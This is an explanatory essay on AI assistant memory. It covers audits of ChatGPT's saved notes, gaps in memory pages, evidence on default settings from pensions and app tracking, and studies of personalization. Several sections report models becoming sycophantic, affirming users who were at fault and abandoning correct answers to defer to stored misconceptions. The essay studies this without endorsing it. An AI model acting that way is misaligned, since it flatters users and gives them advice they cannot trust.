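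Monteiro and colleagues used their own tool, so the study shows what a system could conclude about people, not what ChatGPT had concluded. It also points to inferences that a model could make while answering without saving a note the user could later find, which none of the four beliefs covers. For example, if a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, memory can save the fact that they are ill, but the model could also guess how they get on with their manager without saving that guess.

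The studies by Zhang, Chen and Monteiro and their colleagues involved a total of 56 people, which is enough to show that these misunderstandings exist but far too few to estimate how common they are.

### What ChatGPT saved, and who asked for it

Two audits of real accounts give a much better idea of what the system stores and who decides to store it. Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the 2,050 donated entries as containing personal data as EU law defines it, a broad category that includes a person's name. They also found that 52% of all entries described the user's state of mind. One entry recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was.

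Nearly three quarters of the entries in that 52% recorded desires, a category that included ordinary preferences and goals, so they were less intimate than the figure suggests. Even so, few people would guess that an assistant stores notes on what they didn't know. A language model also sorted these entries, and it agreed with human annotators more often on states of mind (93%) than on personal data.

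Dash and colleagues found no request for 96% of the entries, but they searched for trigger words, which can produce false matches and miss real requests. The search might count "I need to save for a deposit" as a request, and it would miss "from now on, call me Sam." The terms they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 people with saved entries wrote mostly in other languages. Even if the search had missed three out of every four requests, more than 80% of the entries would be unrequested.

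A second audit used a more careful search and got nearly the same result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their findings about memory come from 7,051 entries belonging to 766 of those people. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none in 95.36% of cases. Because two audits of different people in different languages agree, a faulty list of words is unlikely to explain the result.

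Neither search shows whether users would have minded. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they prefer a good work-life balance may be glad that it saves this without being asked. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the impression OpenAI gives. Its documentation on memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). Users can delete saved entries, but they rarely decide what ChatGPT saves.

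### How faithful the notes are

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the entries matched what people had said. They report that 84% are directly grounded in the user's own context. They measured this by how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries. A mistaken entry written by ChatGPT could therefore help a later one pass as well grounded. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the figure fell to 47%.

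In a more informative test, they asked a language model to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, because the model couldn't see files users had uploaded. Taken at face value, though, 9% is about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any.

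One of the weakly supported entries came from a user who had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true and certainly harmless. But turning a passing request into a lasting trait matters much more when the subject is health. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT often does this with temporary symptoms, saving them as permanent features of a profile. In one of their examples, a saved note describes a user with "a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". The note is in the present tense and has no date, so it gives a model reading it months later no indication that the cough has gone.

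This is a weakness of undated notes, but Zaman and Hoque don't establish how often it happens. They give examples, with details altered to protect users, but no count. They also print the notes without the original messages, so the word "persistent" may have been the user's own. Some of their figures are even evidence against the problem being common. Symptom descriptions made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share of high-risk material was about 3.6% in both.

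Their estimate of how much health information ChatGPT saved is also shaky. They report health disclosures in 41% of memory entries, yet they gave 82% of all entries the lowest risk score, which their scale reserves for text with no personal health data or for general questions. At least 1,600 entries must therefore belong to both groups. This is probably because their largest category covers details such as age and occupation, which are supposed to count only when they give context to a medical question. Two people checked 200 of the language model's labels and agreed with 94%, but they reviewed its answers rather than labelling the text independently, which tends to raise agreement.

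Both audits concern ChatGPT's older list of saved notes, since Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced background synthesis. The new system may handle temporary symptoms better, because OpenAI designed it to update notes over time. It may also draw more inferences, since it combines many chats. As far as Zaman and Hoque know, the file that users can download from ChatGPT no longer contains the memory entries, so outsiders will find the new system harder to check and can't repeat either audit on it in the same way.

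### What the memory page leaves out

A user who wants to know what an assistant has stored will open the memory page or ask the assistant. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested both methods in June and July 2026. They invented two people, covering 83 kinds of personal detail, and chose unusual details so that an assistant couldn't get them right by luck. They then worked the details into ordinary tasks on free accounts, without asking the assistants to remember anything.

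Afterwards they deleted the chats, left memory in place and looked for the details in three ways. They tested five assistants, including the companion chatbot Replika. These are the results for the other four, out of 83:

| Where the details appeared | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the memory page | 33 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| In answers to "What do you remember about me?" | 26 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
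| In answers to a separate question about each detail | 59 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| In at least one of the three | 67 | 26 | 28 | 33 |

ChatGPT's memory page showed fewer than half of the details that the researchers eventually found. Claude's page showed most of them, but asking Claude what it remembered was almost useless. To get a fuller picture, a user would have to ask about each detail separately, and someone who had forgotten mentioning a biopsy would be unlikely to ask about it.

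Some of the 59 details may have come from chats that the researchers thought they had deleted, rather than from hidden memories. In another test, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the saved memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 35% when they had deleted only the chats. Two days may be too short a wait, since OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete some information, but users are unlikely to know that. Claude gave the right detail in only 0.6% of its answers after full deletion, and Gemini in none, so the delay isn't inevitable.

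Two invented people are a small sample, and paid accounts may behave differently. The researchers also ran the tests just as OpenAI was introducing its new memory system to paying users, so the free accounts may still have had the old one. Even so, the results make it hard to blame the problem entirely on careless users, because a person could open every page, ask the obvious question and still be wrong about what the assistant has stored.

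Users get even less help understanding when a memory is used and how it changes the answer. One person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues complained that ChatGPT notified users of new memories but never showed which ones it was using, and guessed that it might use them all. ChatGPT's list of sources now partly addresses that complaint. Interviews can't establish whether people would notice that a memory had made advice more cautious, because participants can only describe the effects they have noticed.

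### Using a device without understanding it

Nobody should have to learn about embeddings before using an assistant's memory. People drive without knowing how an engine works, and it seems unfair to hold an assistant to a higher standard. The five things a user needs to know are more like knowing which pedal is the brake than knowing how brakes work. A driver who knows what the pedal does will notice at once if the car fails to slow down.

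Seeing a mistake may help people correct it. O'Brien and colleagues checked programming logs for users who repeated the same mistake in another conversation, using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. Of the 62 conversations in which people asked the text-only chatbot for a picture or another kind of file, no two came from the same address. People at 144 addresses expected it to read web pages, which it also couldn't do, and the mistake recurred at 26 of them. A missing picture is obvious, but the chatbot sometimes produced a convincing summary of a page it had never opened. The difference isn't proof that people learned from the mistakes they could see, because those who failed to get a picture may have given up on the chatbot.

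By this test, users can safely go without an explanation of much of what memory does. If ChatGPT puts a jellyfish on a birthday card for a child who now prefers dinosaurs, the parent will notice and ask for another card. The same goes for the length of a lesson plan or the tone of an email. In each case, the user sees the result, knows what they wanted and can easily correct it.

The job advice in June is different, because overly cautious advice looks the same as good advice. A gas boiler is a better comparison here than a car. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so households rely on trained installers, inspections and alarms rather than on understanding combustion or noticing that something is wrong. The comparison with everyday devices is therefore a weaker argument for leaving things to the user than it first seems, because when a danger is hard to notice, people rely on somebody else to understand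 the device for them.

Someone who favours user control could argue that users need only two rules. They should assume that the assistant may use anything they have told it, and they should ask important questions again in an unpersonalized chat. The first rule takes one sentence to explain and would correct the belief that memory lasts for one chat. The second is harder because people have to remember it at the right moment. Both rules seem worth teaching, but few people have the habit of following them.

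Better design might also make memory easier to understand. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these into 15 categories, including money, health and legal proceedings, and built a prototype called FENCE that uses them. The user picks categories once, and FENCE keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory controls on the same task, and said that with FENCE they understood much more clearly what the system would remember and why.

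That is encouraging because it suggests that some of the confusion comes from the controls rather than from users. But the study measured how well participants felt they understood the system, and all of them had wanted an assistant to forget something, so they already knew that memory could be a problem. Someone who thinks ChatGPT forgets everything when the window closes has no reason to pick a category.

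## How strongly defaults decide, and for whom

People who have no reason to open the memory settings will keep the provider's default. The companies that turn memory on and the critics who want it off both count on this, so it matters a good deal how many people a default influences. Economists and psychologists have measured the influence of defaults in other fields, mostly workplace pensions and organ donation.

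### Why people stay where they are

Researchers usually give four reasons why defaults affect what people choose. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses effort, implied advice and attachment to what one already has. Economists who study saving add a fourth, delay.

| Reason | In a workplace pension | With an assistant's memory |
|---|---|---|
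| Effort | The employee has to fill in a form and pick a fund | A few clicks, once the user has found the right page |
| Implied advice | The default looks like the employer's recommendation | Similar for users who trust the provider, if they notice the setting at all |
| Loss aversion (people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain) | Leaving the plan feels like giving up a pension | Grows with use, because turning memory off means losing months of accumulated help |
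| Delay | The employee means to join next month | The user means to go through the settings some day |

Procrastination can keep people in a default even when they know they would be better off leaving it. Suppose changing a setting takes 10 units of bother, and each week without the change adds 1. Someone who counts future bother at half its size compares 10 today with (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 for doing it next week, so they wait. A week later the comparison is the same, and they wait again. After ten weeks the delay has caused as much bother as the change would have, and they still haven't made it. Carroll, Choi and colleagues model this kind of procrastination in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a 2009 study of US pensions. Their model also includes a more sensible reason to wait, that a more convenient moment may come.

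All four reasons apply mainly to people who know they have a choice. New employees usually hear about the pension from their employer, but someone who has never heard of an assistant's memory isn't putting off a decision about it or taking the default as advice. Such users are probably more likely to keep the memory default than employees are to keep a pension default, and a simpler switch wouldn't help them.

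### Pensions and organ donation

In the best-known pension study, from 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees hired before and after a large US company began to enrol new staff automatically. Summarizing this study and later ones, Carroll and colleagues report that automatic enrolment can raise participation among new hires by more than fifty percentage points. About three quarters of the participants also kept, at first, both the contribution rate and the investments the company had picked. Similarly, someone who leaves an assistant's memory switched on also accepts the provider's choices about what to store and when to use it.

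Part of that early gap comes from employees who put off enrolling rather than decide against it. In NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 55% of employees who had to sign up for themselves were in the plan by their second month, and about 80% were by their twentieth.

The standard reference on defaults in organ donation is a 2003 paper by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and having to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. People could change their answer with one click, so effort explains little of the difference. The 79% also suggests that most of these people were willing to donate once they had to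 answer, and that the opt-in default kept many willing people from becoming donors.

Johnson and Goldstein found an even larger gap between European countries in consent to organ donation. In the four countries with opt-in rules, between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting, compared with at least 86% in the opt-out countries. But actual donations differed much less. After allowing for differences in medical infrastructure, education and religion, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that the donor never expressed. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many.

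Unlike organ donation, an assistant's memory doesn't involve a relative or doctor first considering whether the user would have wanted it. Once memory is on, the software can start saving notes in the next chat. The number of people who stay on the default is therefore a better guide to what happens with memory than with organ donation.

### Asking every new employee

Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when people have to make a choice. Until November 1997, a large US financial services company required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only 5% failed to return the form. The company then moved to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan. The company made the change for administrative convenience and didn't expect it to affect enrolment.

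The researchers compared 2,231 people hired while the form was in use with 2,349 hired a year later. After three months, 69% of the first group had joined, against 41% of the second. The gap was still 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The second group, under the telephone system, took about thirty months to reach the level the first group had reached in three.

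When the company dropped the form, it also improved the plan by adding loans and more funds, which should have narrowed the gap. But Carroll and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of using paper rather than a telephone. The deadline didn't seem to make people choose carelessly. If anything, their savings rates followed their pay, age and family situation more closely than the other group's rates did after thirty months.

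In Carroll and colleagues' model of pension saving, requiring a choice works best when people's needs differ widely and they tend to procrastinate, while poor financial knowledge favours a default. There are reasons for both approaches with assistant memory, since users' needs differ and most know little about it. The researchers think employees are better at deciding how much to save than how to invest it, so they would ask employees how much to save and set a clear default for the investments. An assistant could likewise ask every new user, "Should I remember things about you between chats?" and leave more technical matters, such as background summaries and the retrieval of old messages, to carefully chosen defaults.

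### The size of the average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). For yes-or-no choices, the default shifted the result by about 27 percentage points, so about 27 of every 100 people would have the option under one default but not the other.

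Results varied widely around that average. The default clearly worked in 46 of the datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people took the default as advice or as something they already had.

Several later papers have lowered the estimated effects of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing their costs much. Defaults are one kind of nudge, but not all of these corrections apply to them.

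For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two US teams that test nudges for government agencies. In 126 trials with more than 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a group of trials from academic journals. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of that difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They excluded changes of default from both groups, noting that these tend to have larger effects. The agencies' nudges were mostly reworded letters, reminders and similar messages. The result is therefore a reason to expect less from notices about an assistant's memory, but it hardly affects the argument about memory's default setting.

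The dispute over publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often, is harder to resolve. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) were similarly sceptical in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

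Mertens and colleagues class defaults as "structure" nudges, which change how options are arranged. For this group, Maier and colleagues estimate a corrected average effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and consider the evidence inconclusive. They were much more confident that nudges that only give people information have no average effect. Even the harshest correction is therefore compatible with a moderate effect of defaults, though it doesn't establish one.

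Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The statistical models rest on the assumption that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero requires almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, with most of the harmful results left unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of d = 0.37 among positive results. This is a good objection to the claim that nudges don't work, but a designer can't use an average of the positive results to predict the effect of a new nudge, which might turn out to be one of the failures.

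Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias in the research on defaults and found no sign that it had inflated their average. One test suggested that some large effects were missing from the literature. They advise caution, because these tests become unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools 184 effects of making behaviour easier or harder, and finds the largest average, d = 0.52, for changes to the effort involved. Effort is only one of the reasons defaults work, so that result doesn't establish how strong defaults are, and the average of 27 points could easily be too high. The pension results are more reliable, because they come from whole workforces and are too large for selective publication to explain.

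In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) corrected earlier estimates of the effect of automatic pension enrolment by tracking savings for longer in nine US retirement plans. Employees often change jobs before they have earned the full right to their employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Many also opt out of automatic escalation, which raises their contributions each year. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, and escalation by 0.3%. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time*, employees at companies that adopted both features together initially appeared to save an extra 3.5% of income, but accounting for these behaviours reduced the figure to 0.8%.

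These findings show that the enrolment default produced less retirement money than its designers wanted, not that people ignored it. A memory setting affects an assistant's answers much more directly, because saved notes can change an answer right away, while retirement savings have to be left alone for decades.

Escalation is a closer parallel, because OpenAI has repeatedly broadened what its memory setting covers. Choi and colleagues found that only 40% of employees with the escalation default moved to the higher rate on the first scheduled date. Employees can see the increased contribution on their payslips, and it leaves them with less to spend. Users see nothing comparable when a company extends memory from short notes to all past chats, so they are likely to opt out at a much lower rate.

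### Who follows the default

Some people are much more likely than others to be among the 27 in every 100 whose result depends on the default. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) combined field data with several experiments and found that many kinds of nudges had larger effects on people with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and weaker skills with numbers. They also found that these people gained most when designers preselected a good option and lost most when designers preselected a harmful one.

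Part of the explanation may be that people who know less about a subject feel more uncertain and anxious when deciding, according to the American Marketing Association's *Two Novel Ways to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities* (2021). This comes from a statistical analysis of how the measures were related, so it is less secure than the main finding. The experiments also needed choices with a recognizably better option, and choices about an assistant's memory often have none. The finding that people with little knowledge are easier to move, in whichever direction the designer has picked, still carries over to those choices.

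The pension data from Carroll and colleagues fit this pattern. When employees had to sign up on their own initiative, higher-paid, older and married employees joined sooner. Requiring employees to say whether they wanted to join barely changed the savings of those who saved most. It helped those in the bottom half, and those at the 25th percentile ended up with much more because they had started about two years earlier.

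*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people respond to nudges about equally whether or not they are told about them. Their response does depend on whether they already wanted the option. This is slightly reassuring, since it suggests that a default can't easily push people into something they firmly oppose, but users can't oppose an assistant's memory feature until they know it exists.

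The evidence so far supports the worry about naive users. If nobody prompts them to choose, the default probably has more influence on them than on anyone else.

### How banks undid an opt-in rule

People are less likely to keep a default when a company prompts them to change it, as US banks showed after a 2010 rule made certain overdraft fees opt-in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) compares this rule with automatic pension enrolment. Both were designed to protect people who did nothing, but employers had little reason to talk their staff out of a pension, whereas banks earned money from each customer who opted in to the fees.

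Staying with a default usually takes no effort. In a Credit Slips blog post on the research, *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Willis explains that banks reversed this by making the overdraft default harder to keep than to leave. Tired or confused customers are then likely to give up the protection. A bank can also target the customers who are worst off without the default, and Willis warns that those who opt out may be the people who would have benefited most from staying.

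Willis names four conditions under which a protective default will not hold, and memory that is off by default would meet all of them. Providers have commercial reasons to want memory on, and they can reach the user in every conversation. Most users find the subject confusing, and many have no settled view on whether they want an assistant to remember them.

People who don't understand an assistant's memory feature keep the default setting if nobody mentions the feature, and many will probably follow the provider's recommendation if the assistant suggests turning memory on.

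Willis may be too pessimistic in concluding that protective defaults are unlikely to work against motivated companies unless lawmakers add firmer rules. *Making Consumer Finance Work*, a later law review article, used data from every US bank and zip code and found that the overdraft reform had left consumers better off. A default can still help the people who keep it, even if many of those it was meant to protect opt out.

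### Permission to track on iPhones

Apple's App Tracking Transparency is the closest large digital case. Before April 2021, Apple let an iPhone app track a user across other companies' apps unless the user opted out. Since then, apps have had to ask first. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* analyses billions of ad displays in 19 countries and finds that the change reduced the share of Apple users' US traffic that advertisers could track.

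Estimates of how many people say yes differ enormously:

- Soon after the launch, IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT* reported figures from Flurry, an analytics company. They showed 4% of US users opting in and 12% worldwide.
- Adjust, another analytics company, found about 16% in May 2021 and 25% a year later, according to Pixel Envy's *Adtech Company Report Finds Increasing Rate of iOS Users Opting Into Tracking*.
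- More recent figures from AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, put the rate just under 51% in France and at 47% in Germany, as CMOtech UK reports.

These figures don't establish a rise from 4% to 50%, because the companies cover different apps and countries and may count differently. Flurry's *App Tracking Transparency Opt-In Rate* explains that Apple's "Denied" category combines two groups of users that the company can't tell apart. Adjust's increase is better evidence of a trend because both numbers come from one source. All three companies serve the advertising and app industries, which want a high rate.

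Even by the highest estimates of opt-in, about half of users refuse tracking, although agreeing takes one tap. This is a much better result for an opt-in rule than Willis's account suggests. A likely reason is that Apple, rather than the app, controls the permission box and its two buttons. Developers can add a sentence giving their reason, or show their own screens before and after, but they cannot hide Apple's "no" or make it slower to press than "yes". DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell, in *Ask App Not to Track*, examined how the 200 most popular free apps used these messages and screens.

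The iPhone case differs from assistant memory in two ways. More people would presumably agree to memory than to tracking, because memory benefits them directly while tracking mostly benefits advertisers. Also, an assistant's provider usually controls both the memory setting and how users are asked about it, without a third party like Apple in between.

### How much carries over to memory

None of these studies measured what percentage of people change an AI assistant's memory setting. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT Health can't substitute for that percentage, because it concerns a different setting and covers only people who had already connected health data.

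If the default for memory had the average effect reported by Jachimowicz and colleagues, moving 27 in every 100 people, then 2.7 million of ten million users would have memory only because the provider had turned it on. The real number could be far from this, and it depends heavily on what the provider does with people who start with memory off. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 95% of users keep memory when it is on by default. If it is off and nobody mentions it, perhaps 5% turn it on, so the default determines the outcome for 90% of users. If the assistant asks everyone on the first day and 70% say yes, the default determines the outcome for only 25%. The gap between the two cases is probably large in reality as well.

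Defaults also tend to last when they favour the provider. A provider that turns memory on has no reason to talk people out of it, so that default should hold about as firmly as automatic pension enrolment does in its first months. If the provider has to leave memory off, it has a strong reason to keep asking people to turn it on. Defaults that restrain the provider therefore need rules about how and how often it may ask, or an outside company like Apple to control the prompt.

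OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could remove much of this guesswork by publishing a few numbers. The most useful would be the share of accounts that have ever changed the memory setting, split between users who changed it after being prompted and users who looked for it themselves.

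## Whether personalization helps or harms people unaware of it

The strength of a default matters only if the setting changes the replies people get. The main worry is that personalization changes advice in ways users can't see. Most researchers who study this ask a model the same question with and without information about the user, then compare the replies. Naive users get the same replies as experts would, but they are less likely to suspect that stored notes affected those replies.

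### Taking the user's side

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to everyday use. For two weeks, 38 US college students used the study's chatbot for anything they would normally ask an AI assistant. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, money, health and food.

The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and reworded them so that any of the students could plausibly have sent them. Each reworded post ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators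 about 82% of the time.

The models answered each question with no context, with unrelated machine-written conversations, with a student's real chats, or with a memory profile that a model distilled from those chats. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context, and how many percentage points the real chats and the profiles each added.

| Model | No context | Real chats | Memory profile |
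|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in 30% of replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The forum may have misjudged some of the conflicts, but that can't explain the increase, because the questions were the same in both cases.

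The real chats contained everything the profiles were based on, yet they affected Gemini and Claude much less, so the increase can't come only from knowing more about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect it comes from the instruction to personalize, which came with the profiles but not the chats. Unrelated conversations also added 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so part of the real chats' effect may come simply from having a lot of text in the context.

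If the instruction causes most of the problem, a provider could fix much of it by rewording the instruction, but the figures would also be a poor guide to any particular product. The researchers built the profiles themselves because the developer access they used didn't let them test the companies' own memory features.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations take on the user's political outlook. Students rated how closely explanations of ten US policy topics matched their own views. Adding the students' chats to the model's context made no difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it could not infer them at all. Students rated the explanations with and without context differently about half the time, but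 they saw the two side by side, whereas someone using an assistant normally sees only one.

### Advisers and debating partners

Personalization can also make a model more likely to challenge the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles with randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model compared each personalized reply with a generic one.

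On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%, and the models often used the profile to suggest a different diagnosis. For example, an assistant that knew about a user's divorce might reply that their job isn't the real source of the strain. That could be perceptive or a presumptuous guess from an old note.

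When the models had to defend a position in a debate, profiles had the opposite effect, and the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 70% of pairs. In longer debates, with one model playing both sides, a profile alone didn't make the model give up its position more often. It gave way more when the other side kept appealing to personal experience. Under the same kind of pressure, it also tended to abandon a user's long-term goal in favour of what the user wanted right now. An assistant is in much the same position when someone asks about quitting their job, gets a cautious answer and argues back with stories about their awful manager.

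Kelley and Riedl also used 250 questions from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues drew on. Profiles made the replies to those questions warmer but didn't change how the models assigned blame. The studies used different models and measures, but their results most likely differ because Kelley and Riedl's profiles were random and the models weren't told to use them. Extra warmth therefore looks like a more dependable effect than a change in blame. It can matter even when the verdict stays the same, because people may mistake a very sympathetic reply for agreement.

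### How a memory loses the correction

A user's stored beliefs can also lead a model to get facts wrong. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a note about a user's false belief before a factual question. In one example, the user's school had taught that the Great Wall is visible from space. Of the three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was affected most, with its accuracy falling from 56% to 40%.

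The researchers wrote those notes themselves, whereas *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested notes written by commercial memory systems. The team, from the AI company Writer, simulated conversations in which a user states a misconception, the assistant politely corrects it, and the user sticks to it. They then asked the model a related question, giving it either the whole earlier conversation or only what Mem0, MemOS or Zep had kept from it. Developers use these three products to add memory to their assistants.

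The table covers moral questions that the model answered correctly without context. It gives the share of these questions on which the model switched to the answer that the user's mistaken view supported.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6% | 55% | 48% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 70% | 61% | 32% |
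| MiniMax 2.5 | 9% | 47% | 31% | 17% |

Most of the models did well when they could read the whole conversation, so the misconception alone caused little harm. The harm came mainly from what the memory systems stored, which tended to be short statements of the user's belief without the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was about the same whether the assistant had agreed with the user (44%) or firmly challenged them (42%), but it fell to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake.

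Suppose a user says in March that a slow biopsy result must mean cancer, and the assistant explains why it needn't. If the system saves only the user's belief, the assistant's advice in June will be based on a fear it has already addressed. The user remembers the explanation and has no reason to expect this.

The effect was much smaller for science and medicine. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 abandoned 4% of its correct answers and Qwen 3.5 abandoned 14%. Given the whole conversation instead, GPT-5.2 abandoned 1.5%. Training probably gives models firmer information about biology with which to correct a user's mistake, while a moral opinion looks more like a preference to respect. The simulated users were designed to be stubborn, so these percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary chats.

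Accurate memories had a similarly strong effect in the other direction. When the user's stored view was right, it corrected most of the model's mistakes on the moral questions. GPT-5.2 made few mistakes to begin with, answering about 95% of the questions correctly without help, but the result suggests that models rely heavily on whatever the memories contain. Whether personalization helps or harms then depends largely on whether the memories are accurate, which users who have never opened the memory page can't check.

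### Notes that don't belong in the answer

Even an accurate note about a user can do harm in the wrong conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions preceded by 4 to 16 notes about the user. When the notes included irrelevant details from another part of the user's life, they distorted the median model's reply in 53% of cases. When the notes recorded a belief or self-image that shouldn't have affected the answer, the median model deferred to it in 98% of cases. When the question called for a stored fact, the median model failed to make full use of it in about 17% of cases.

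The first two rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a user will encounter. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if even one of three replies was bad. The notes did contribute to the failures, which became much rarer when the researchers removed them or swapped in another user's notes.

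| Model | Distorted by irrelevant notes | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed useful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of both kinds of harmful failure among the 18 models, but it missed useful notes much more often than Claude or Gemini. Its low failure rates may be partly due to using memory less.

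Newer models have improved unevenly. A memory profile didn't make GPT 5.1 more agreeable in the study by Jain and colleagues, but in tests by Bensal and colleagues, Mem0's notes caused the later GPT-5.2 to lose two fifths of its correct answers to moral questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which could do better or worse.

### Repairs inside the memory system

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the highest rates of sycophancy. They also tested how well each version recalled facts from long conversations, because a change that reduced sycophancy by making the system forget everything would be useless.

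| Version | Correct moral answers lost | Score for recalling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41% | 73.6% |
| Instruction that notes may be mistaken | 27% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20% | 75.2% |
| Conversation summaries instead of notes | 13% | 75.7% |

The summaries prevented more than two thirds of the errors without reducing recall, and they were about as short as the notes they replaced. So an assistant can have memory without this much sycophancy. But the summaries couldn't be updated, and over months they would start to contradict each other. The version that included the assistant's replies also tended to record corrections as if they were the user's own opinions. OpenAI's newer system composes an updated account from many chats, so it may have some of the same advantage, but Bensal and colleagues didn't test it.

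Keeping unwanted notes away from the model is harder. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the notes that were close in meaning to the question. With a strict threshold, distortion by irrelevant notes fell from 50% to zero, and deference to the user's beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But the models then failed on 97% of the questions that needed a stored fact, up from 20%, so the filter had little advantage over turning memory off.

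Letting another model select the notes did less damage to useful memory but left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because notes about the user's beliefs are often relevant to the question. The best compromise the researchers found was a set of instructions, tuned automatically on examples, for the model to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

Only the provider can make repairs of this kind, which would help even people who have never heard of memory. If companies adopt them and let outsiders confirm that they work, the argument for turning memory off by default becomes weaker. Until then, passive users depend on whichever version the provider runs.

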